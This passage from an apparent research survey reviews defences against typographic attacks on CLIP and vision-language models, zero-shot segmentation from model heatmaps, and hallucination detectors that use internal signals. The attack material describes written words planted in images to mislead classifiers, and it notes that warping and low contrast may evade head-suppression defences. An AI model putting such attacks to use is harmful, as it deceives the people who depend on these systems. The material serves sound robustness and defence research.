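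A spurious cue is harder to remove when nobody knows what it is. TextSpan comes closest to helping, because it labels heads without being told which task or cue matters, and a person could check the labels for anything suspicious. But it can only find cues that its pool of sentences describes. Zaazou and Thomas mention medical classifiers that misjudge a disease because of the scanner that took the image. A pool of general descriptions of photographs is unlikely to include a sentence about the scanner unless someone already suspects that it matters.

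## Resisting misleading text written in images

People can also deliberately mislead a classifier by adding text to an image, so that the classifier labels the image by the text rather than by what it shows. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The Decoder described an example in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because the picture included a handwritten note saying "iPod".

Ordinary spurious cues mislead a classifier because they appeared with an object in its training data, as ponds did with ducks. In a typographic attack, someone adds the cue deliberately and can choose any word, even one that never appeared with such an object. The model reads the word correctly but wrongly treats it as evidence of what the object is. A defence therefore has to weaken the model's ability to read text, which many users want, or control when that ability affects the answer.

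The attacks come from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). In a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, the study found single neurons that respond to one idea in several forms. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a neuron that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. The researchers made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. An attacker can exploit the weakness with only pen and paper. Many later models are also vulnerable. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 models in which accuracy fell by an average of 26%.

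### Finding the heads that pass on text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that bring written words into CLIP's image vector. They took images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and printed the name of a wrong class on each one. At every layer, they trained two probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The object probe improved gradually through the network. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half, and passed 99% accuracy by the last layer in every model. Its accuracy rose after attention blocks and tended to fall after MLPs, which suggested that attention heads bring in the written words.

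To score the heads, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, which told them exactly which patches contained writing. A head's score is the share of its attention to patches that lands on text, summed over the photographs *x*:

$$T^{l,h} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathrm{text}(x)} \alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}.$$

Here α is the class token's attention weight on patch *i*. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network.

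The researchers then tried the heads in order, starting with the highest score, and set each one's contribution to the class token to zero. If this raised accuracy on attacked images, the head stayed off. If not, they skipped it. They stopped when the next useful head would have cost a full percentage point of ordinary accuracy, or after ten skips in a row. These are the results on ImageNet-100, in per cent:

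| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked images, original model | With Dyslexify | With text blurred | Change on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 |

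On photographs of objects with real sticky notes, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. The largest loss of accuracy on ordinary images was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on a dataset of aircraft types. Hufe and colleagues also tried the defence on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of images, added text reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads brought it back to 81.4%. On another set, the defence recovered only 5 of the 16 points lost.

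The blurring column comes from a defence that uses no knowledge of CLIP. An off-the-shelf text detector finds the writing, and a filter blurs it before CLIP processes the image. This worked better than Dyslexify on all five models and changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points. However, it has to run on every image, whereas switching off heads requires no extra computation after the initial search. The test may also overstate how well blurring works, since a detector should find words printed in Arial more easily than handwriting, and Hufe and colleagues reported no blurring results for the sticky notes. Even so, blurring is probably the better first option for anyone who only wants a robust classifier.

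### Removing features or training a prefix

Earlier in 2025, Joseph and colleagues removed SAE features from the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 instead of removing heads. They selected features much as they did for bird backgrounds, but compared pictures with and without added text. They also included any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. Setting these 495 features, out of 49,152, to zero raised accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attack images, from 66% to 72%. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

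A trained defence did about as well as the SAE defence. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained one extra token that goes before the class name in the text prompt, and left CLIP itself unchanged. In the comparison by Joseph and colleagues, it scored 73% on RTA-100. It also scored higher than the SAE defence on Disentangling, a set of about 180 sticky-note photographs, by 83% to 79%. The SAE defence scored higher on a third set, PAINT, by 67% to 66%. Joseph and colleagues call this state-of-the-art performance, but PAINT has only 110 images, so the difference is about one photograph. Users can combine the two methods because one changes the text side of CLIP and the other changes the image side. Together they reached 88% on Disentangling but did no better than the best single method on the other two sets.

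Dyslexify, by Hufe and colleagues, also had mixed results against the same trained defence. On ViT-L, it scored higher on RTA-100 (71.0% versus 62.2%) but lower on Disentangling (60.6% versus 82.8%).

### One dictionary per head

A head may attend to text without passing on the word, so attention weights could pick out the wrong heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore examined what the heads output. For each attention block in the last fifth of the network, they trained a relative of the SAE called a transcoder, which predicts what the block adds to the residual stream:

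$$z = f([W_1x_1, \dots, W_Hx_H] + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each head's output *x* has its own encoder matrix *W*, so every feature in *z* belongs to exactly one head. With a shared encoder, one feature could combine the outputs of a head that responds to cats and a head that responds to letters.

Two scores then separate text features from object features. The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that most activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats gets a high score because its images look alike. A text feature gets a low score because it responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little in common besides text.

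The text attribution score measures which patches drive a feature. Let *g* be how well each position's value vector matches the feature, and *a* the class token's attention weights. The feature's activation is then the weighted sum *b* = Σ aₖgₖ, and its gradient with respect to the raw attention score *s* of patch *j* is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b).$$

This gradient is positive when extra attention to patch *j* would strengthen the feature. Liu and colleagues add text at a known place in the image, average the positive gradients separately over the text patches and the other patches, and divide the text average by the sum of the two. A head's text attribution is the average of this ratio over its features. They select heads whose clarity is at least one standard deviation below their layer's average, or whose text attribution is unusually high.

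In a selected head, they move all of the class token's attention onto the class token itself, so nothing from the patches gets through. They can do this for every image or only when the head is unusually active. For the second option they measure the length φ of the head's contribution to the class token, and its mean μ and standard deviation σ on text-free images. The head goes off only if

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta.$$

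Averaged over five CLIP models, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score, always on | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
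| Text attribution, always on | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The largest gain, 46.9 points, comes from one model, ViT-H/14, on Disentangling, with the clarity score and always-on suppression. Gating reduces it to 38.1. The reported loss of up to 1% in ordinary accuracy is an average over models. ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points under the clarity score, and gating cut that loss to 0.4. Liu and colleagues reran Dyslexify with less data than the original paper used, and that paper's average on PAINT, 72.2%, is higher than any in the table. The clarity score requires no labels, but Liu and colleagues tuned the cutoff for text attribution and the gate's θ on attacked images whose classes they knew, so the term "label-free" needs qualification.

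The choice of heads matters. For each model, Liu and colleagues compared the selected heads with 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. Across models, the average effect of the random sets on attacked images ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points on average. The selected heads beat the best random set on every model, though by only 0.2 points on ViT-bigG.

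Knowing which heads carry text is useful, but naming their features with a dictionary adds little to the defence. Ranking heads directly by gradients, with no dictionary, predicted the effect of switching each one off better than dictionary-based text attribution did (a rank correlation of 0.65 against 0.57 on ViT-B/16). *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, replaced the learned features with random directions and found the heads in less than a minute per model. Its average gains on the four attack sets were 17, 27, 20 and 19 points, compared with 16, 30, 17 and 19 for text attribution with trained dictionaries. The per-head dictionaries do help the clarity score, whose ranking became much less accurate when Liu and colleagues built it on a shared dictionary.

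The attackers in all these tests did not adapt to the defence. Hufe and colleagues consider it infeasible to test against adaptive attackers, because nobody can optimise written words with gradients. That conclusion seems hasty, since an attacker can try many wordings, fonts and positions. *Not What You Asked For* describes an existing attack in which a language model plans what to write and where. In their work with per-head dictionaries, Liu and colleagues found that scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words on ViT-B/16, so changing the wording probably won't evade the defence. They suggest that extreme warping and very low contrast are more promising for an attacker.

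### Vision-language models

Dyslexify protects only the class token. LLaVA and similar models also use the vectors at the patch positions, which still contain the text, and Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may be less effective for these models.

Liu and colleagues adapted their method by setting the selected heads' outputs to zero at every position. They tested this in the image encoders of seven VLMs from the Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, but not in LLaVA. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark they used, RIO-Bench. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% of questions correctly on clean images and 49.9% under the easiest attacks. The defence raised accuracy under these attacks to 52.3%, recovering about 2 of the 45 points lost. No other model gained more, and the InternVL models hardly changed.

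On Gemma-3 12B, one random set of heads did as well as the selected heads against the easy and medium attacks. The selected heads did better only against the hard attacks, by 28 questions out of 3,166. On Qwen3-VL 8B, the improvement is too large to be chance, but without a comparison to random heads it is little evidence that the choice of heads matters. The defence works well for CLIP as a classifier but has not yet shown much benefit in VLMs.

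### When the text matters

Suppressing text can remove information the user needs, such as the label that distinguishes two medicine bottles or the words on a street sign. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss on IIIT5K, a word-recognition test in which CLIP has to pick the written word from a list. With the shorter lists, Dyslexify reduced accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% on ViT-B, and from 63.5% to 51.3% on ViT-H. Across all models and lists, the drop was between 8 and 30 points. They advise against using the modified models for anything that requires reading. The small loss in ordinary accuracy does not reflect this problem, because recognising objects in ImageNet rarely depends on text.

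Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss of reading ability in either CLIP or the VLMs. Gating is unlikely to prevent this loss, because the gate responds to unusually strong activity in a text head, which a genuine street sign should cause just as a planted word does. Whether the text matters depends on the question, but CLIP's image encoder processes the image without the question. A model can ignore the label on a photographed bottle when asked "What object is this?", but needs to read it when asked "Which medicine is this?"

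Waseda and colleagues argue that existing tests encourage models to ignore text, although a driving system has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs at the same time. They found that neither strong VLMs nor existing defences balance recognising objects and reading text well, and used their benchmark to train a model to use text selectively. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the image encoder, so that the same picture can produce a vector for the object or for the word. *QuISE* (2026) leaves the model unchanged. The VLM first identifies any text that could influence its answer to the question, and QuISE then replaces only that text with words unrelated to the question or the picture.

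## Segmenting images without segmentation training

Researchers can use a model's internals to find the patches of an image that match a given word. This gives a rough outline of the object, even if the model was never trained on outlines.

Segmentation means deciding which pixels of an image belong to which object. Models usually learn it from masks, which are outlines that people have drawn or checked. Interpretability researchers call segmentation zero-shot when the model has not been trained on masks and the user names the object in words.

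### Tasks and scores

The easiest task is to separate one object from its background, and the usual tests provide the object's class. Labelling every pixel from a list of classes is harder, because the method must choose between classes such as "dog" and "sofa" for each one. When the list can contain any category a user describes, researchers call the task open-vocabulary semantic segmentation. *DCP-CLIP* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many systems that train on masks to do it. Referring segmentation means finding the object that matches a description, such as "the man on the left in a red shirt", in a picture that may contain several men.

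Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. It can be misleading when objects are small. If a duck covers 20% of a photo, a method that finds no duck at all still scores 80%. Intersection over union (IoU) avoids this by comparing the predicted mask *P* with the true mask *G*:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}.$$

The empty mask scores zero for the duck. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages IoU over classes or, in some papers, over pairs of masks. Mean average precision (mAP) evaluates the heatmap before it is turned into a mask, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is high if pixels on the object generally score above pixels off it.

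### Heatmaps from CLIP's patches

Using their decomposition of CLIP's image vector, Gandelsman and colleagues add up the contributions of each patch *i* over all heads and layers, then take the inner product with the text vector for a description *t*, such as "An image of a duck":

$$s_i = \Big\langle \sum_{l,h} c_{i,l,h},\; M_{\mathrm{text}}(t) \Big\rangle.$$

A patch scores highly if it pushes the image vector towards the description. Some patches might do this for almost any description, so the researchers subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class names. The patches that remain above a threshold form the mask.

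The method reached 75.2% pixel accuracy, 54.5 mIoU and 81.6 mAP on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photos that mostly show one central object. The earlier method with the highest mIoU, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), traces relevance back from the output through the layers. It scored 69.2%, 47.5 and 78.3, respectively.

The size of this improvement is uncertain. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) lists the same scores for the patch method but 79.7% and 62.0 mIoU for the method of Chefer and colleagues, which would put the older method ahead. It also reports the older method slightly ahead on PascalVOC photos that contain a single class, by 57.1 mIoU to 56.2. Differences in code could explain the conflicting results. A reproduction study, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*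 (2025), traced differences in the segmentation scores of two other heatmap methods to small differences in implementation.

The patch method has a clearer advantage when there are several classes to tell apart. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) used both methods with the same CLIP ViT-H-14 to label every pixel in PascalVOC. The patch method reached 43.4 mIoU and the older one 19.2.

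### Heatmaps from image generators

In an image generator, the cross-attention weights for a word can serve as the heatmap. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned these weights into masks for Stable Diffusion 2. Their method, DAAM, enlarges the attention map *F* for word *k* from every denoising step *t*, layer *l* and head *h* to the size of the image, and adds them all up:

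$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,l,h} \tilde{F}_{t,l,h,k}[x,y].$$

The mask contains every pixel whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total in the image.

Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and outlined the objects by hand. With τ = 0.4, DAAM scored 64.8 mIoU on 80 common classes, compared with 20.4 for a mask covering the whole image and 84.0 for Mask2Former, a segmenter trained on masks of those classes. On all the nouns in the captions, DAAM scored 60.7 and Mask2Former 32.5, because Mask2Former has no labels for the other nouns. CLIPSeg, which was trained on masks with text descriptions, beat DAAM on both, with 78.6 and 71.6. DAAM gives every attention head equal weight, whereas *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects the heads that respond most to the relevant kind of concept.

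Newer generators such as Flux are diffusion transformers, in which image patches and prompt words attend to each other and both change from layer to layer. This makes attention maps harder to use for a word outside the prompt, since adding the word would change the picture. ConceptAttention, the method of Helbling and colleagues, avoids the problem with extra tokens that can read from the image but cannot affect it:

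1. Encode each concept, such as "dog" or "grass", with the text encoder T5.
2. At each layer, process the concept tokens with the weights that the model uses for prompt words. They attend to the image patches and to one another, while the patches and the prompt ignore them.
3. Take the attention block's output vectors, *o* for each patch and *c* for each concept, and compute their inner products.
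4. Apply a softmax over the concepts at each patch, so that the concepts compete, and average the results over the last ten of these layers.

An attention weight shows only how strongly one token reads from another, whereas the output vector contains what the token has gathered. To segment a real photo, the researchers add noise to it, as if it were a half-finished picture, and run it through Flux. These are their results, in per cent:

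| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation, accuracy | mIoU | mAP | PascalVOC, single class, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP patches | CLIP | 75.2 | 54.5 | 81.6 | 56.2 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 64.5 | 47.6 | 78.0 | 45.0 |
| DAAM | SD-XL | 78.5 | 64.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| Attention maps | Flux | 74.9 | 59.9 | 87.2 | 54.8 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 83.1 | 71.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| Attention maps | DINO | 82.0 | 69.4 | 86.1 | 64.3 |

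DAAM's mIoU differed by 17 points between two generators, so we can't learn much from comparing methods run on different models. A comparison within Flux is more useful. Using output vectors instead of attention weights raised mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation from 59.9 to 71.0, which is good evidence that the choice of internal signal matters.

DINO's score, in the last row of the table, makes the overall result less impressive. DINO learned from images alone and doesn't take text, so its attention map highlights whatever stands out, yet it came within 1.6 points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. Nearly every photo in that benchmark has one obvious object, so it is a weak test of whether a method can connect a word to the right part of the picture.

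### Labelling every pixel

Photos with several classes are a better test. On these, Helbling and colleagues report 51.4 mIoU for ConceptAttention on PascalVOC, against 38.1 for CLIP patches, 27.0 for Flux's attention maps and 11.0 for DAAM on SD-XL. Chakraborty and colleagues reran three of these methods and extended the comparison to five more datasets. Their results on four of the six, in mIoU, include Seg4Diff, which reads attention in Stable Diffusion 3:

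| Method | PascalVOC | Pascal-Context-59 | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP patches | 43.4 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 23.5 |
| DAAM | 5.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| ConceptAttention | 52.7 | 44.6 | 22.2 | 19.0 |
| ConceptAttention + MAVISEG | 57.4 | 50.6 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Seg4Diff | 46.7 | 48.4 | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| Seg4Diff + MAVISEG | 53.2 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 29.8 |

Despite scoring 5.9 on PascalVOC, DAAM has a higher mAP there (75.7) than ConceptAttention (71.1). An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the "sofa" map is 0.6 on the sofa and 0.5 everywhere else, while the "dog" map is 0.4 on the dog and 0.1 everywhere else. Each map scores its own object above the rest of the image, which is all that mAP measures. But "sofa" has the higher score at every pixel, so the dog gets the label "sofa" too. Chakraborty and colleagues describe DAAM's maps as informative individually but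 not comparable across concepts.

MAVISEG leaves the model and the original heatmap method unchanged, and improves the scores afterwards. It averages them over several denoising steps. It also builds an average feature vector for each class from 300 unlabelled images, so that it can compare a patch with the typical appearance of a dog as well as with the word "dog". Finally, it links each patch to the patches with the most similar features and lets scores spread along these links:

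$$F \leftarrow \alpha P F + (1 - \alpha) S.$$

*S* contains the scores from the earlier steps, *P* contains the strengths of the links, and α = 0.9. A patch with an uncertain label in the middle of a dog can then take its label from patches that the model represents similarly.

The average gain over the six datasets was 4.0 points for ConceptAttention and 4.5 for Seg4Diff. On PascalVOC, most of the gain came from spreading scores, which alone raised ConceptAttention from 52.7 to 56.4, while the average class vectors alone lowered it to 51.8. The gains support Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that the generator contains more information about where things are than earlier methods extracted. They also credit refinement with putting generators ahead of CLIP on ADE20K and Cityscapes, but in their table Seg4Diff was already ahead without refinement, and ConceptAttention remained behind CLIP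 on both datasets even with it.

### Finding the object a sentence describes

For referring segmentation, *RefAM* (Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues, 2025) uses the heatmap only to choose a point. It averages Flux's attention maps over the words of the sentence, takes the highest point, and passes it to Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which draws the mask. RefAM requires no new training, but the outline comes from SAM, which was trained on masks, rather than from the generator.

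Words such as "a" and "with" attract a lot of attention to irrelevant parts of the picture. RefAM therefore adds more of these words to the sentence, along with a few colours, and discards the attention maps for all the uninformative words. The added words draw background attention away from the words that matter. On the validation images of RefCOCO, a standard set of photos with descriptions of objects, RefAM reached 52.2 mIoU, compared with 49.5 for HybridGL, the best earlier method without extra training. On RefCOCOg, HybridGL scored higher, with 51.3 to RefAM's 48.1.

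The extra words improved the results, but their meaning explains only part of the gain. In a video test, they raised the share of points that landed on the right object from 59.8% to 68.9%, while random vectors in their place raised it to 65.5%. On RefCOCO, handling spatial relations separately, after extracting them from the sentence with an ordinary grammar parser, raised IoU, pooled over all validation images, from 28.5 to 40.0. The extra words added another 2.7 points.

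### Segmenters trained on masks

Models trained on masks are still more accurate. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Segment Anything that finds every instance of an object named by a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Its training data include 52 million masks that people and AI checkers verified and 1.4 billion made without human involvement. It scored 60.8 mIoU on Pascal-Context-59 and 65.2 on Cityscapes, compared with 53.8 and 29.8 for the best MAVISEG results. The two teams may have scored the datasets differently, which makes the gap on Pascal-Context-59 uncertain but is unlikely to explain the much larger gap on Cityscapes.

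A trained segmenter is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs outlines of ordinary objects. Heatmaps are more useful for words that don't correspond to an object with a clear outline. Nobody can say exactly which pixels are "running", so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well DAAM's maps matched such words on a five-point scale. Verbs and adjectives averaged about 4, or "good", and adverbs and numerals were closer to "fair".

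### What a good mask proves

Many of these researchers use segmentation to check their heatmaps as well as to produce masks. Tang and colleagues reason that if DAAM's maps are accurate, they should line up with the objects people outline. Gandelsman and colleagues likewise follow a standard protocol for evaluating explanations. But a faithful explanation shows what the model relied on, which may not be the object.

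If the background made CLIP label a landbird in the Waterbirds dataset as a waterbird, a faithful heatmap for "waterbird" should highlight the water, so it would score poorly as a segmentation of the bird. A heatmap that outlined the bird would score well but would not show what caused the error.

A good mask can come from a model that played no part in the classification being explained. DINO's attention maps beat every CLIP method in Helbling and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-Segmentation, although they contain no information about how CLIP classifies images.

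DAAM maps where each word of a prompt influences a generated image. Tang and colleagues found that its maps for adjectives spread far beyond the objects they describe. When they kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed, so the broad map showed the adjective's influence more accurately than an outline of the object would have.

The best argument that CLIP's patch scores are faithful is that they come from an exact decomposition of the image vector, which holds whether or not the resulting mask is accurate. But a patch's score doesn't necessarily reflect the pixels in that patch, because earlier layers have already moved information between positions. In a photo of a duck on a pond, a patch on the duck may carry information about the pond.

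A more direct test is to remove the highlighted patches from the image and measure how far the model's score for the class falls, compared with removing the same number of random patches. This is harder for image generators because Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even small changes to the input produced very different pictures, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in the picture to one word.

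## Detecting hallucinations from internal signals

A heatmap for "duck" shows which patches of a photo match the word. If no patch matches, a caption that mentions a duck is probably wrong. Several detectors use this idea to flag false words in captions written by VLMs. Others measure how much the model attends to the picture while it writes a word, or estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes anything.

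### Kinds of hallucination

A VLM hallucinates when its text doesn't match the image. Suppose a photo shows only a white duck on a pond. A caption that mentions a boat contains an object hallucination. Calling the duck brown is an attribute error, and placing it beside the pond is a relation error. A claim that this species lives only in Australia, if false, is an error of world knowledge, because the photo can't show where the species lives.

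A detector that looks for matching patches could catch the boat, but it would probably miss the wrong colour and position, because the photo does contain a duck and a pond. Most detectors that use internal signals look only for object hallucinations. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on these, partly because they have the clearest right answers.

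The strongest current models still make visual mistakes, though often of other kinds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning helped little with visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, the share of question groups it answered correctly every time fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

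Kelly and colleagues give no separate figure for invented objects. They also kept only questions that some model had got wrong, so their results don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Two other benchmarks had similar results. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 20% of 8,573 failures by 24 models came from misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. Models still make object errors, but a detector that finds only invented objects would miss many of the mistakes the best models now make.

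### Scoring captions and detectors

To test a detector, researchers need to know which words in a caption are false. Most use CHAIR, a measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It usually runs on COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked every object of 80 types. A program searches the caption for the names of these objects and their synonyms, and counts a mention as a hallucination if nobody marked that object in the photo. CHAIR has two scores:

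$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

If two captions mention eight objects between them and one is false, CHAIR_I is 1/8 and CHAIR_S is 1/2.

CHAIR matches words without considering their context, which produces errors. Chen and colleagues give the example of a caption that describes an empty park as a good place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It also counts the colour orange as the fruit, and objects named in the writing on a shirt as objects in the scene. If a photo contains one person and the caption invents a second, CHAIR misses the error. It also misses false objects that are not on its list.

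Chen and colleagues left "orange" out of their main analysis. They also repeated the analysis after asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to discard words that didn't refer to objects in the image. This removed 10–15% of the objects for three of their models but hardly changed how the detectors compared.

A detector gives each mentioned object a score, with higher scores meaning a hallucination is more likely. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated object scores higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. Because hallucinations are the minority, a detector can have a good AUROC even if many of the objects it flags are real.

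AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more sensitive to this problem. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated objects that the detector flags. Lowering the flagging threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of objects that are hallucinated, which was 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B in Chen and colleagues' tests.

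### Comparing a word with the image patches

The simplest detectors use only the model's output probabilities. One computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word it generated. Another computes the entropy of the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which is high when the probability is spread across many words.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, looked inside the model instead. They applied the logit lens to the image patches as these pass through the language model. Let *h* be the activation of patch *i* after layer *l*, and *W* the model's output matrix. The model's internal confidence in an object *o* is the highest probability that any patch gives it at any layer:

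$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{l,i})_o.$$

The hallucination score is 1 − c_o. For example, if the probability of "duck" peaks at 0.6 in a middle layer at one patch of the pond photo, and the probability of "boat" peaks at 0.02, then "duck" scores 0.4 and "boat" scores 0.98. It is surprising that this works, because the model was not trained to predict words at the image patches. The same probabilities can be used to locate objects. With LLaVA, this reached 54.3 mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation, slightly above the 53.6 that Jiang and colleagues measured for CLIP's patch contributions.

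Jiang and colleagues report that internal confidence improved AUROC over output probability by 50% on captions from InstructBLIP and 45% on captions from LLaVA, using the 7-billion-parameter version of each model. These are probably relative gains, but even then output probability can't have scored above 67% on InstructBLIP, because a 50% gain would have taken AUROC past 100%. Chen and colleagues, however, measured 81.1% for output probability on InstructBLIP and 88.1% for internal confidence, a gain of only 7 points.

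The two teams handled multi-token words differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Jiang and colleagues took the highest output probability among a word's tokens, while Chen and colleagues used the first token. The highest probability can be high even when the photo contains no hot dog, because the token "dog" is easy to predict once a model has written "hot".

The logit lens compares patches with a fixed vector for each word, so "bank" has the same vector beside a river as it does on a high street. Contextual Lens, which Phukan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the activation *t* that the word has in this particular caption. It takes the cosine similarity with the closest patch:

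$$s_{\mathrm{CL}} = 1 - \max_{l,\,i}\; \cos(h_{l,i},\, t_l).$$

GLSim, by Park and Li (2025), adds a comparison with the scene as a whole. It uses the logit lens to choose the *k* patches that give the object the highest probability, and averages their similarity to the word. It also measures the word's similarity to *r*, the activation at the last token of the prompt, which has had a chance to gather information from the entire image:

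$$s_{\mathrm{GLSim}} = 1 - \Big[\, w \cos(r, t) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}\,k} \cos(h_i, t) \Big].$$

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, *w* is 0.6 and *k* is 32.

### Measuring attention

SVAR (summed visual attention ratio) measures how much the model attends to the image while it processes the word. It adds up the attention weights *A* from the word *t* to all *N* patches over a range of layers, by default 5 to 18, and averages over the *H* heads:

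$$s_{\mathrm{SVAR}} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{l,h}(t, i).$$

The minus sign means that a word with little attention to the image gets a high hallucination score.

PAS (prelim attention score) measures attention to the caption so far. Let *C* be the set of caption tokens that the model has already written, and *ā* the attention weight averaged over the heads of one layer, by default the first. The score is the total weight that the word *t* gives to those tokens:

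$$s_{\mathrm{PAS}} = \sum_{c \in C} \bar{a}(t, c).$$

An attention head's weights sum to one, so the more it attends to earlier text, the less it attends to the image. A model that relies on its own words may mention a boat that isn't in the image because it has just written "pond". Some methods, such as VIB-Probe, use internal signals like these both to detect errors and to intervene in the model.

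Both attention scores inherently depend on the length of the caption. Suppose the image and prompt take up 600 positions and a head spreads its attention evenly. After 10 caption tokens, the earlier caption gets 10/610 of the attention, or 1.6%. After 100 tokens, it gets 100/700, or 14%. PAS would rise and the attention to the image that SVAR measures would fall, whatever the photo shows.

### A baseline that ignores the picture

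Researchers already knew that VLMs hallucinate more towards the end of a caption. Models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and as the caption grows they may infer more objects from those already mentioned. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a detector that uses only a word's position in the caption, and a second version that divides this position by the caption's length.

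They asked six VLMs to describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail, and scored each object at its first mention. The table gives AUROC in per cent:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3VL-8B | InternVL2-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 72.2 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
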